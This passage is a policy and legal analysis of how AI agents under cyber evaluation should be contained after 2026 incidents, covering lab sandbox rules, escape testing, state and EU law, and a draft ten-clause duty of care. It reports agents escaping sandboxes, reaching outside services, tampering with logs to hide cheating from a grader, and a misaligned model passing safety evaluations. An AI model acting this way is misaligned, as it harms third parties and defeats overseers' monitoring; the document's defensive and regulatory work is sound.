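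The guidance complements an earlier guide to agents in ordinary use, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that American and Australian agencies published the earlier guide on May 1 with their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, the agencies tell organisations to keep meaningful human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. In a hacking test, irreversible actions would include publishing a software package or writing to a stranger.

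Other advice for ordinary use applies less well to evaluations. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in the controls grows. But a tester measuring the most an agent can do has to give it a lot of autonomy from the start. The nearest equivalent is to run the test offline first.

### A closed network by default

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI now all start from a closed network, but they allow different exceptions. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, outside testers and Anthropic's own staff should run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox that can reach only the model's API, the interface through which software calls the model. They should keep the API keys outside the sandbox and verify the configuration before every evaluation.

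Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need the internet. For unreleased models, it works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect when the model leaves its declared scope and halt the run. This partly answers Ciaran Martin's objection to testing without monitoring, since the decision about access now depends on the monitoring. But Anthropic and the evaluator decide what counts as "reliably", and both want the test to go ahead.

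Anthropic has also built a classifier that looks for a model probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting online. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026), the classifier can block an action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a human reviewer.

OpenAI's August rules deal more with what happens after one part of the system fails. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that no single compromised workload or supporting service can open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. In July, one compromised package server was enough to open such a route. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced accounts' permanent privileges.

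The August rules require stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes and for software that an agent could compromise through its output, such as an automatic grader. Even without a login for the grader, an agent might be able to take it over by writing a specially crafted file that the grader then opens. A grader running outside the sandbox might also have the internet access that the agent lacks.

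OpenAI had only started to apply these rules when, on September 20, a single setup error let an agent in training reach an outside chatbot. This was close to the kind of failure the August rule was meant to make harmless. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, goes further and describes offline environments for training and evaluating frontier models, with several layers of isolation.

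OpenAI says the security work caused great cost and delays to its frontier research, and in August many of its workloads were still paused until engineers could move them to the new environments. A court applying Learned Hand's formula would count the cost and delays as part of the burden of taking precautions. A small testing firm would find that burden harder to bear, though it may need to secure far fewer machines.

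### Fitting the sandbox to the test

In August, AISI pledged not to resume its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened control of internet access, set up live monitoring, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. On October 1, it reported that it had made all three changes, with support from the NCSC. The work also covered how AISI makes decisions about risk during an evaluation, which matters because the July connection was deliberate.

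AISI describes this work as a first phase, after which it could resume most but not all of its evaluations. When it published its incident report in August, it was also still agreeing the scope of an outside review with METR and searching past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. Anthropic's first review missed the January incident, which suggests that the search is worthwhile.

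For test design, AISI points to its sandboxing protocol, which recommends fitting the sandbox to the evaluation. The operator works out what the test needs, considering tools, host and network separately. For example, a test of whether a model can explain a known type of attack needs no tools, so the operator can withhold them and put little effort into isolating the host and network. A capture-the-flag task needs a strong boundary around the host and a network that reaches only the targets.

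This approach lets an operator do without a strong virtual machine when the model only answers questions. But it can fail if the operator considers only the test and not the model being tested. That happened in July, when AISI relied on a judgement about internet access that it had made for earlier models.

OpenAI's rules take more account of the model. They apply the strictest safeguards to any workload involving Astra or OpenAI's specialised cyber models, and to all other cyber-related work. Including all cyber-related work covers easy break-ins like those at Irregular, which a rule based only on the model's ability might miss. An operator probably needs to combine the two approaches, starting with what the test requires and then strengthening the boundary for a stronger model.

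AISI now says evaluators should assume a capable model may try to act beyond its task. Anthropic's experiment with a model it deliberately trained to be misaligned supports this. The model was more willing than Anthropic's production models to escape sandboxes and attack infrastructure, but eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that it could still appear largely normal on broad safety evaluations. A good result on such an evaluation is therefore a poor reason to give a model a weaker sandbox.

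### Attacking the sandbox before the test

Anthropic wants outside testers to try to break their own containment before they begin an evaluation. According to Captain Compliance, they are meant to analyse the sandbox's settings first and then have the model try to escape, without internet access and under close human supervision. Kelly, on the blog of the software company Waxell, adds that the model should be told to stop and report if it escapes. Ideally the attempt takes place inside a second sandbox and lasts a long time, since a real evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

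Telling the model to escape makes the check much cheaper than watching ordinary runs. If an agent gets out in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one escape is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

An agent busy with its assigned task might escape in 1 run in 10,000, and the operator would then need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one escape. If the same agent escapes in 1 run in 10 when told to, 29 runs are enough. These rates are invented, but the gap between them is the reason to test containment by telling the agent to escape. If the agent fails, the result holds only for that model, configuration and amount of effort, so the operator has to repeat the test when any of them changes.

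OpenAI is automating such attacks so that its models can test the boundaries continuously. It groups the models' findings in the new environments into three types: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. Each type has a counterpart in the July incident. The findings suggest that labs still need to attack an environment after strengthening it.

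Anthropic searched its earlier internal evaluations for the same kinds of problem. It found no case in which a model had escaped Anthropic's own sandbox and reached an unauthorised outside resource. It did find several configuration errors that models had exploited, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. These errors are a good reason to check the settings before each evaluation, even at a company that has found no such escapes.

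### Clear instructions and solvable tasks

Under Anthropic's rules, every prompt must name the permitted and prohibited targets and actions, and the limits of the network. Testers should tell a model that it *should not* access the internet, rather than that it *does not have* access, because a prohibition still applies if the model finds an open connection.

In Anthropic's replays, explicit prohibitions worked but could become much less effective within a few turns, which supports both this rule and ASD's warning not to rely only on prompts. Even if the model ignores a written scope, a monitor can check the agent's actions against it.

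AISI now checks that a task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route, and Kelly lists a similar check among Anthropic's practices. Broken tasks seem to be common. Anthropic reviewed its production reinforcement-learning environments in the spring and flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included broken tasks, configuration errors and opportunities to cheat. Those environments were for training, but ExploitGym estimates that an even larger share of its tasks is impossible by the intended route.

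Some useful tests can't pass this check. AISI planted no way into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, so it had no intended route to confirm before the first model got through. In such a test, the agent needs a working way to report that it is stuck, and the boundary has to hold against an agent that keeps trying.

### Who can make an operator comply?

Anthropic's rules are probably the most binding on outside operators. eSecurity Planet reports that any organisation evaluating the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must follow them. Anthropic controls access to those models, so it can presumably refuse an evaluator that doesn't comply. OpenAI has promised to review its own arrangements for outside tests. Paubox, a secure email company, reports that the review includes how OpenAI assesses requests for internet access and what conditions should stop a test.

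It is a little awkward for a developer to set rules for the organisations that judge its models. A developer could use a demanding security rule to keep out a critical evaluator, though nothing suggests that Anthropic has done so. The rule is also hard to object to when the alternative is another open connection. Public standards would reduce the problem because the developer wouldn't write them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers, but hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

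A developer's rules for its own staff raise the opposite problem, since no outsider can refuse the developer access to its own model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one response, in which the company has started to give a METR team access like an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. With this kind of access, METR could examine settings and logs that an outsider can't see, although the public would still depend on METR's judgement of them.

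OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases in November. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in the setting where it is trained or used. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. That argument no longer holds for models that can take over Zero Energy. A safety case for testing one of these models would have to show that the environment can contain it, with evidence such as the network settings and the results of escape attempts. A written argument would at least give reviewers specific claims to dispute.

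The table compares the main requirements. "From outside" means without the operator's cooperation, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Requirement | What each source prescribes | Where they agree or differ | Can anyone check it from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Anthropic: none by default. OpenAI: offline environments for frontier models. AISI: a reason for each grant | Agree on a closed default, differ on exceptions | No, it takes network settings and traffic records |
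| Strength of the sandbox | AISI: fitted to the test. OpenAI: strictest for its strongest models and cyber work. Anthropic: hardened by default | Agree on isolation, differ on what determines its strength | Partly, since anyone can attack a copy of open-source sandbox software but can't see the operator's settings |
| Credentials | ASD: limited and short-lived. Anthropic: API keys outside the sandbox. OpenAI: fewer permanent privileges | Compatible | No |
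| Attacks on the boundary | Anthropic: before an evaluation. OpenAI: continuously | Differ on timing | Only if the operator publishes the results |
| Live monitoring | ASD, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all include it | Agree on the need, differ on when to alert, block or stop | No |
| Shutdown | ASD: test the procedure. OpenAI: pause if doubt remains. Anthropic: end a run that leaves its scope | Compatible | Only if the operator lets someone watch a rehearsal |
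| Written scope | Anthropic: in every prompt. ASD: never rely on prompts alone | Compatible | Only if the operator publishes the prompt |
| Solvable tasks | AISI and Anthropic: check before the run | Agree | Yes for public benchmarks, no for private ones |
| Outside review | Anthropic: METR has access and publishes. AISI: a METR review of its incident | Agree on using METR, differ on scope | Yes, once METR publishes |

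## What do AI laws and regulators require of testing?

Four laws written for advanced AI apply, or will soon apply, to the companies whose agents reached outside systems in 2026. All four cover at least some testing, but none specifies how to isolate a sandbox. The three American laws probably would not have required developers to report most of that year's incidents.

| Law | In force | Does it reach a model still in testing? | Level of care | Deadline for reporting an incident |
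|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Whatever the developer's own published framework promises | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Yes, for catastrophic risks | The same, described "in detail" | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Yes, for catastrophic risks | The same, with a yearly outside audit | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
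| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Disputed | Reduce systemic risks and keep "adequate" cybersecurity | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |

### What the state laws cover

*California SB 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces, shares most of its wording with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both state laws cover anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer's duties begin well before release. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

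A large developer has to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack would fall under these rules if the computing power used to train it passed the threshold.

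The laws apply less clearly to tests at a contractor. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but giving someone a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. None of the laws defines "internal use", so a developer could argue that a test on Irregular's machines is neither deployment nor internal use. That argument probably fails for the framework as a whole, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and use of any kind.

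### A standard the developer writes for itself

The legislatures of California and New York both wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But the phrase appears in their statements of findings and intent, not in the rules a company can break. A large developer must instead follow its own framework. If it doesn't, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

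This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer risks a fine if it promises to test every outgoing connection before each run and an engineer skips the test, but it risks very little by promising "appropriate isolation". The laws do require each framework to address national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, so advice like AISI's could become binding on a developer that adopts it in its framework.

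The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit of compliance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls this a first for a US state AI law.

New York's law doesn't let the courier sue over a violation, but it preserves existing kinds of claims. The courier could still sue for negligence and cite a developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence of carelessness.

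California came closer to writing reasonable care into a statute with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to "take reasonable care" to prevent their largest models from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, Newsom then convened a working group, and SB 53 was an attempt to put its recommendations into law. The newsletter calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel". (The center's lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047.)

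SB 1047 would have done less for test safety than its language suggests, because its duty to take reasonable care over safeguards would not have covered evaluation. A developer would have had to meet that duty before using a model for anything beyond training and "reasonable evaluation". Two other parts of the bill were more useful. Before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down every copy of the model it controlled. Such a shutdown took OpenAI days in July. Developers would also have had to report a critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been harmed.

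### Is a sandbox escape a "critical safety incident"?

California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident
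- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it doesn't meet the definitions based on weights and loss of control. Its cost is not public, but nothing suggests that it reached the billion-dollar threshold. The courier's $80,000 would also fall far short. A lawyer could argue that any harm is enough once a model has evaded its developer's control, since the laws list evasion among the ways a catastrophe might happen. But the more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens.

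The remaining definition, deception, is the only one that doesn't depend on injury or damage. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter message logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader. The laws exclude deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but ExploitGym was designed to elicit software exploits, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. It is less clear whether the deception demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. Tampering with a log to get a better score seems to be weak evidence of that, though the organised attack around it seems stronger.

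The other incidents fit even less well. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its posts to look harmless, but it was deceiving members of the public, not its developer. At Irregular, the agents mostly used an open connection.

Amendments narrowed California's definition of a reportable incident by limiting some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The change spares officials many trivial reports, but it also removes the reports that would come early enough to help. In May, an OpenAI team noticed agents getting onto the internet. No outsider was known to have been harmed, yet this was the best warning anyone had before July.

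The reporting deadlines differ more than the definitions. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. All three shorten this to 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were connected to the Hugging Face attack, so a 15-day limit would have expired on August 4 and a 72-hour limit on July 23. It notified the Australian government more than three weeks after finding the Medicare breach, which would have missed both limits. These cases are only illustrations, since neither clearly meets the definition of an incident and two of the laws were not yet in force.

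A victim would learn little from a report. The reports go to state agencies, which publish only anonymised totals, and the reports are exempt from public-records laws. None of the three laws requires a developer to notify the organisation its agent broke into.

New York may be able to improve on this without a new statute. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the act gives a new state office rulemaking power, and the act's text allows that office to consider further reporting requirements. California officials must review each year which models and developers the state's law covers, but that review doesn't include the definition of an incident.

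### The EU's research exemption

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of control. It also requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the computers that hold it. The cybersecurity duty is mainly about preventing theft of the model, so the duty to reduce systemic risks better fits a case where a sandboxed agent attacks third parties.

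The safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice gives detailed guidance for these models. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code. They have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The chapter allows two days for a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A breach is reportable even if no one is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack fits the Code far more easily than it fits the state laws.

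OpenAI seems to have accepted this in the Hugging Face case, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier story about the company notifying the EU under the Act. But Soares reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public index of software packages.

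The main dispute is whether the Act applies to such tests at all. It excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals* reproduces, also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before that point. Read literally, those words exclude the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

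The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties for a model last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus. Gori describes the Act as product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market, which makes it hard to tell how the Act applies to an accident with an unreleased model.

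The Commission has some good arguments. The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks arising from a model's *development*, which would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was already public, so testing it was not pre-release research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though this argument is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic didn't set out to test on real companies. A deliberately open test like AISI's comes closer to real-world testing, but AISI doesn't sell models. On balance, the exemption looks fairly strong for a model that never leaves the lab but weak for one already on sale.

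### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. According to its director, Lucilla Sioli, in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, the Commission can demand information, obtain a model to evaluate, fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, restrict a model's availability in Europe. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

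OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as summarised by Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that in its first requests to leading developers the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. No regulator has come much closer to asking for evidence of containment. Virkkunen considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

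By December 6 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would directly test the exemption.

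Even if the Commission wins that argument, its strongest remedy may not help much, because withdrawing a model from sale has no effect if the model was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down one model and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as restricted internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such a restriction would protect third parties better than a recall.

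### What the Federal Trade Commission could reach

The US has no federal equivalent of these laws, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against almost any unfair or deceptive business practice. In October, the agency confirmed that it had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

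Deception is the simpler legal theory. If a company falsely told customers that it tested its models in isolated environments, the FTC would need to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, but not that the company intended to mislead them. It would be hard to bring a deception case against a company that promised nothing about its sandboxes.

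A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test resembles Learned Hand's comparison of burden and risk, and it applies even if the company made no promise. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the agency to treat a hotel group's poor data security as unfair after hackers stole guests' payment details. Unlike those guests, who were the hotel's own customers, the people whose records an agent reads on a courier's server have no dealings with the developer. But they are still consumers, and they are even less able to avoid the harm.

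The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates it. The order has to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order that required a laboratory to adopt "reasonable" security without naming the practices it had to change. An order about AI agents under test would therefore have to specify the precautions the company must take, and none of the AI laws specifies them.

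### Evaluators outside these laws

AISI and CAISI, the British and American government evaluators, fall outside the developers' duties in all four laws. The three state laws bind those who train frontier models, and the EU Act binds those who provide them. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include only nongovernmental bodies. All three states exclude risks from lawful activity of the US federal government. That exclusion would cover CAISI's tests but not AISI's. The EU's AI Office also falls outside the developers' duties when it runs a model to evaluate it.

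Irregular is a private company, but most of these duties don't apply to it either unless it trains its own frontier model. New York also exempts universities, while California has no matching exemption, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

A developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of its frontier models, wherever the test takes place and whoever runs it. If Mythos 5 had caused such an incident on AISI's network, Anthropic would have had to report it. But AISI held the network records, and none of the four laws would have required AISI to show them to Anthropic.

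## How could a duty of care for agentic evaluations be written?

No law yet spells out the care an operator must take when it tests an AI agent, but most of the terms such a law would need already exist in public commitments, official guidance and research proposals. The draft duty below combines these terms. No legislature, court or regulator has adopted it.

The draft borrows several terms from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) by NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cyber security. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI. The document's ten practices range from preparing for an incident to reporting it publicly. Because they are voluntary, they do not establish who is responsible for a failure.

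### Who owes the duty, and to whom?

The operator should owe the duty because it controls the sandbox. The developer should owe it too, because it supplies the model and decides whether to switch off the safeguards. Each would be responsible for what it controls, and a company that tests its own model would have both sets of responsibilities.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) divides responsibility differently. The report, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, draws on 39 experts. It lists controls for outside evaluations and makes the developer responsible for all the technical ones. Responsibility is shared for most of the procedural controls and all the contractual ones, and the evaluator has sole responsibility for none. This division suits the report's main concern, that someone will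 steal or tamper with the model, but it would be a poor way to protect strangers from an agent, because the evaluator often controls the network settings, as Irregular did.

The developer and operator would owe the duty to anyone outside the test whose computers, accounts, data or time the agent could foreseeably affect. Including time would cover people like the volunteer maintainer whom an agent pressed to accept malicious code. A statute could also count the cost of investigating a break-in as damage, which would remove the courier's biggest obstacle in a negligence claim, and it could bind government evaluators. A voluntary code could do neither, though a court might still treat it as evidence of what careful operators do.

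### Three levels of precaution

A test that only asks a model questions doesn't need the precautions of a cyber range, so the draft needs a way to sort tests by risk. Hurel and colleagues offer a template for this in their Access–Risk Matrix. The matrix lists the kinds of access an evaluator might receive, from sending queries to altering the model's internals, and rates how much each adds to risks such as model theft or leaked credentials. A high rating means the access is a primary means of attack, a medium rating means it helps meaningfully, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. Altering the model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access overall.

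The ratings themselves can't simply be reused for agentic evaluations. The access that matters most in these evaluations is the ability to run code and reach a network, and for this the matrix rates only two risks: hidden instructions that get past the model's safeguards, and attackers who keep their access through compromised tools. It doesn't cover an agent breaking into a third party's server, because Hurel and colleagues considered only risks that people cause or amplify. They published in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack.

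The draft keeps the method but rates what the agent receives. A test belongs to the highest level that any of its features reaches.

| Level | When it applies | Sample test | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model can't run code or use tools that act on other systems | The model explains a known type of attack in text | A written scope and saved records |
| 2 | The agent can run code or use such tools, and every route out is closed | A capture-the-flag task on a private network | All ten clauses below, and a program that stops the run if traffic leaves the sandbox |
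| 3 | The agent has any live outside connection, even through a mirror or proxy, or a model with reduced safeguards has already beaten a similar boundary | A cyber range where the agent can read online documentation through a proxy | Level 2 terms for every closed route, plus a written reason for any connection, the developer's approval, and review of messages and uploads before they leave |

Internet access alone is enough for level 3, because the break-ins at Irregular took little skill. Ability counts only when the model also has reduced safeguards and has beaten a comparable boundary, since a strong model in a well-sealed sandbox may be safer than a weak one on the open internet. The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, treats any test with reduced safeguards as higher-risk. The draft is more lenient at level 1, because a model without tools can't break into anything.

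Level 2 covers every task in which an agent runs code, whether or not the task involves hacking. OpenAI's first message board began with an agent looking for a protein database file, so a rule limited to cyber evaluations would have missed it.

### The ten clauses

1. *Scope.* The operator writes down which systems the agent may act on and what it may do there, and gives the agent the same limits in its instructions.
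2. *Exits.* Before each run, the operator tests every route out of the sandbox from the inside.
3. *Names.* Before each run, the operator checks every fictional name against real domains and package indexes.
4. *Shared services.* The operator lists every service that more than one run can reach, and everything that service can reach in turn.
5. *Credentials.* The sandbox holds no credential that works on a real outside system.
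6. *Solvability.* Someone has completed the task by the intended route in the same environment. If nobody has, the operator records that and limits how long the agent may try.
7. *Abort.* The agent has a command that ends the run, and the operator has tested it.
8. *Monitoring.* A program watches the run as it happens, and a named person on duty can stop it without anyone's permission.
9. *Notice.* The operator tells the developer, and any other customer who used the same environment, within 24 hours of finding an out-of-scope action. It tells the victim within 72 hours.
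10. *Review.* Approval for the test lapses when a stronger model, a larger token budget or a new tool arrives, and after any failure of the boundary.

The written scope should state which targets the agent may attack and whether it may register, publish, upload or write to people. In AISI's July test, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside internet providers and made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that any real system used it. AISI had meant the agents to act only within the range, but the list of networks they could attack didn't cover whether they could open accounts elsewhere.

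Raftari would also turn the scope into a signed file that a machine can enforce, so that the limits still hold if the network is open by mistake. A program outside the agent's reach checks each proposed action *a*:

Allow(*a*) = [*a* ∈ *S*] × [*r*(*a*) ∈ *W*] × [risk(*a*) < *τ*] × [*q* is valid]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false, so one false statement blocks the action. *S* is the set of permitted actions, *r*(*a*) is the system that the action touches, *W* is the list of permitted systems, *τ* is a limit on risk, and *q* is an authorisation that expires. Suppose an agent at Irregular tries to log in to the real company's website. Logging in is a permitted action, but the website isn't on the list, so the result is 0. The rule works only if *W* lists numeric addresses inside the test network. If *W* listed the fictional company by name, the real website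 would pass, because the real company has the same name.

Names can also cause trouble when nobody owns them. In the PyPI case, the package name was unclaimed, so Claude Mythos 5 was free to register it. An operator can avoid many of these problems with web addresses ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. These addresses look artificial, though, and the agent may infer from them that it is in a test.

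The credentials clause would let an operator plant fake passwords for the agent to find, and Raftari recommends using fakes unless a real password is necessary. OpenAI's agents used passwords that strangers had left online. The clause can't prevent that, and only the scope and the network controls address it.

Checking that a task can be solved helps protect strangers and also makes the measurement more reliable. In May 2026, before any of the incidents became public, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* described broken tasks as common enough to treat as a standard risk to valid results. Missing files and unreliable tools can make a capable model look weak. For tasks that nobody has solved, Raftari suggests that a person should review the run after repeated failures.

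Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers tightened containment quickly after the summer but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models. A clause that merely required monitoring would do little about this, since a slow monitor would satisfy it. Raftari proposes comparing the time needed to intervene with the shortest time in which an agent could do harm. Monitoring is enough by itself only if

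*t*(alert) + *t*(decision) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm)

Suppose the alert takes two minutes, the decision to stop the agent takes five, and stopping it takes one. Eight minutes may be fast enough to interrupt an agent that is still scanning a network, but an agent can email a stranger in seconds, so at level 3 messages and uploads are held for review.

The notice clause includes other customers because one faulty environment can affect several developers. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on August 7 Irregular declined to say whether clients beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the same problem. Google confirmed a case of its own six weeks later. Google may have known privately long before then, but no publicly known requirement set a date by which Irregular had to tell it. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend a channel for outsiders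 to report incidents, which Hugging Face could have used to report what it found.

A larger token budget triggers a review because it can make the same model more capable. OpenAI reports that AISI improved performance on a cyber range by up to 59% by raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. Approving a sandbox for the smaller budget doesn't show that it will contain the model at the larger one.

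A failure should trigger a review even if no one was hurt. The US agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's limits or oversight, whether or not it affects an outsider. They define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in May would fit the definition of a control incident, though it probably wasn't a reportable incident under the state laws.

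### Turning "appropriate isolation" into a test

A clause that requires "appropriate isolation" is easy to sign and hard to break. Hurel and colleagues find the same weakness in the EU's Code of Practice, which promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access without saying what that means. For a level 2 test, the draft would replace the phrase with this:

> Before each run, a program inside the sandbox, with the agent's privileges, tries to connect directly to the internet, look up an outside domain name, upload data, reach the cloud provider's internal addresses and reach another run's sandbox. The run starts only if all five attempts fail, one permitted internal connection succeeds, and the operator's own server on the internet has received nothing. The operator keeps the dated results.

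Two people who disagree about everything else could read the results and agree on whether the operator complied. The new wording is also narrower than the old. It covers the network but not the strength of the virtual machine, so isolation needs a second sentence:

> If a published fix addresses a flaw that could allow an escape, the operator installs it within seven days or stops using the machine for tests.

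OpenAI's cluster would have failed this requirement because it still had a publicly known kernel flaw after several weeks. Seven days is arbitrary, and three might be better. But a specific number is more useful than a requirement for "appropriate" isolation, because people can debate and revise the number, while any operator can claim that its isolation was appropriate.

An operator could comply with both sentences and still have an agent escape through a flaw that nobody has reported, so the draft doesn't treat compliance as proof of safety.

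### Fixed rules or a general standard?

Lawyers call a requirement like "test these five exits" a rule and one like "take reasonable care" a standard. A rule takes a lot of work to write well, because someone has to identify the danger in advance, but it is easy to follow and enforce. A standard is quick to write, but each operator, and later a court with experts on both sides, has to work out what it requires.

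Rules suit situations that arise often and in much the same way. Operators start thousands of runs, and an open connection is dangerous in nearly all of them, so it would be wasteful for each operator to decide afresh whether to check for one. Whether a particular test needs the internet, however, depends on the model, the task and what the developer will do with the result, so a fixed rule would probably be too strict for some tests and too lax for others.

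The draft combines a general duty with ten specific clauses. An operator must take reasonable care, and breaking a clause counts as a failure to do so unless the operator can show that following it would have been more dangerous. But following all ten isn't automatically enough. If a monitoring alert shows that agents are taking over an internal server, the operator can't carry on, even if no clause mentions that kind of server. The general duty also lets a court weigh costs and risks, as in Learned Hand's formula, in cases nobody foresaw.

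### What a safe harbour would do

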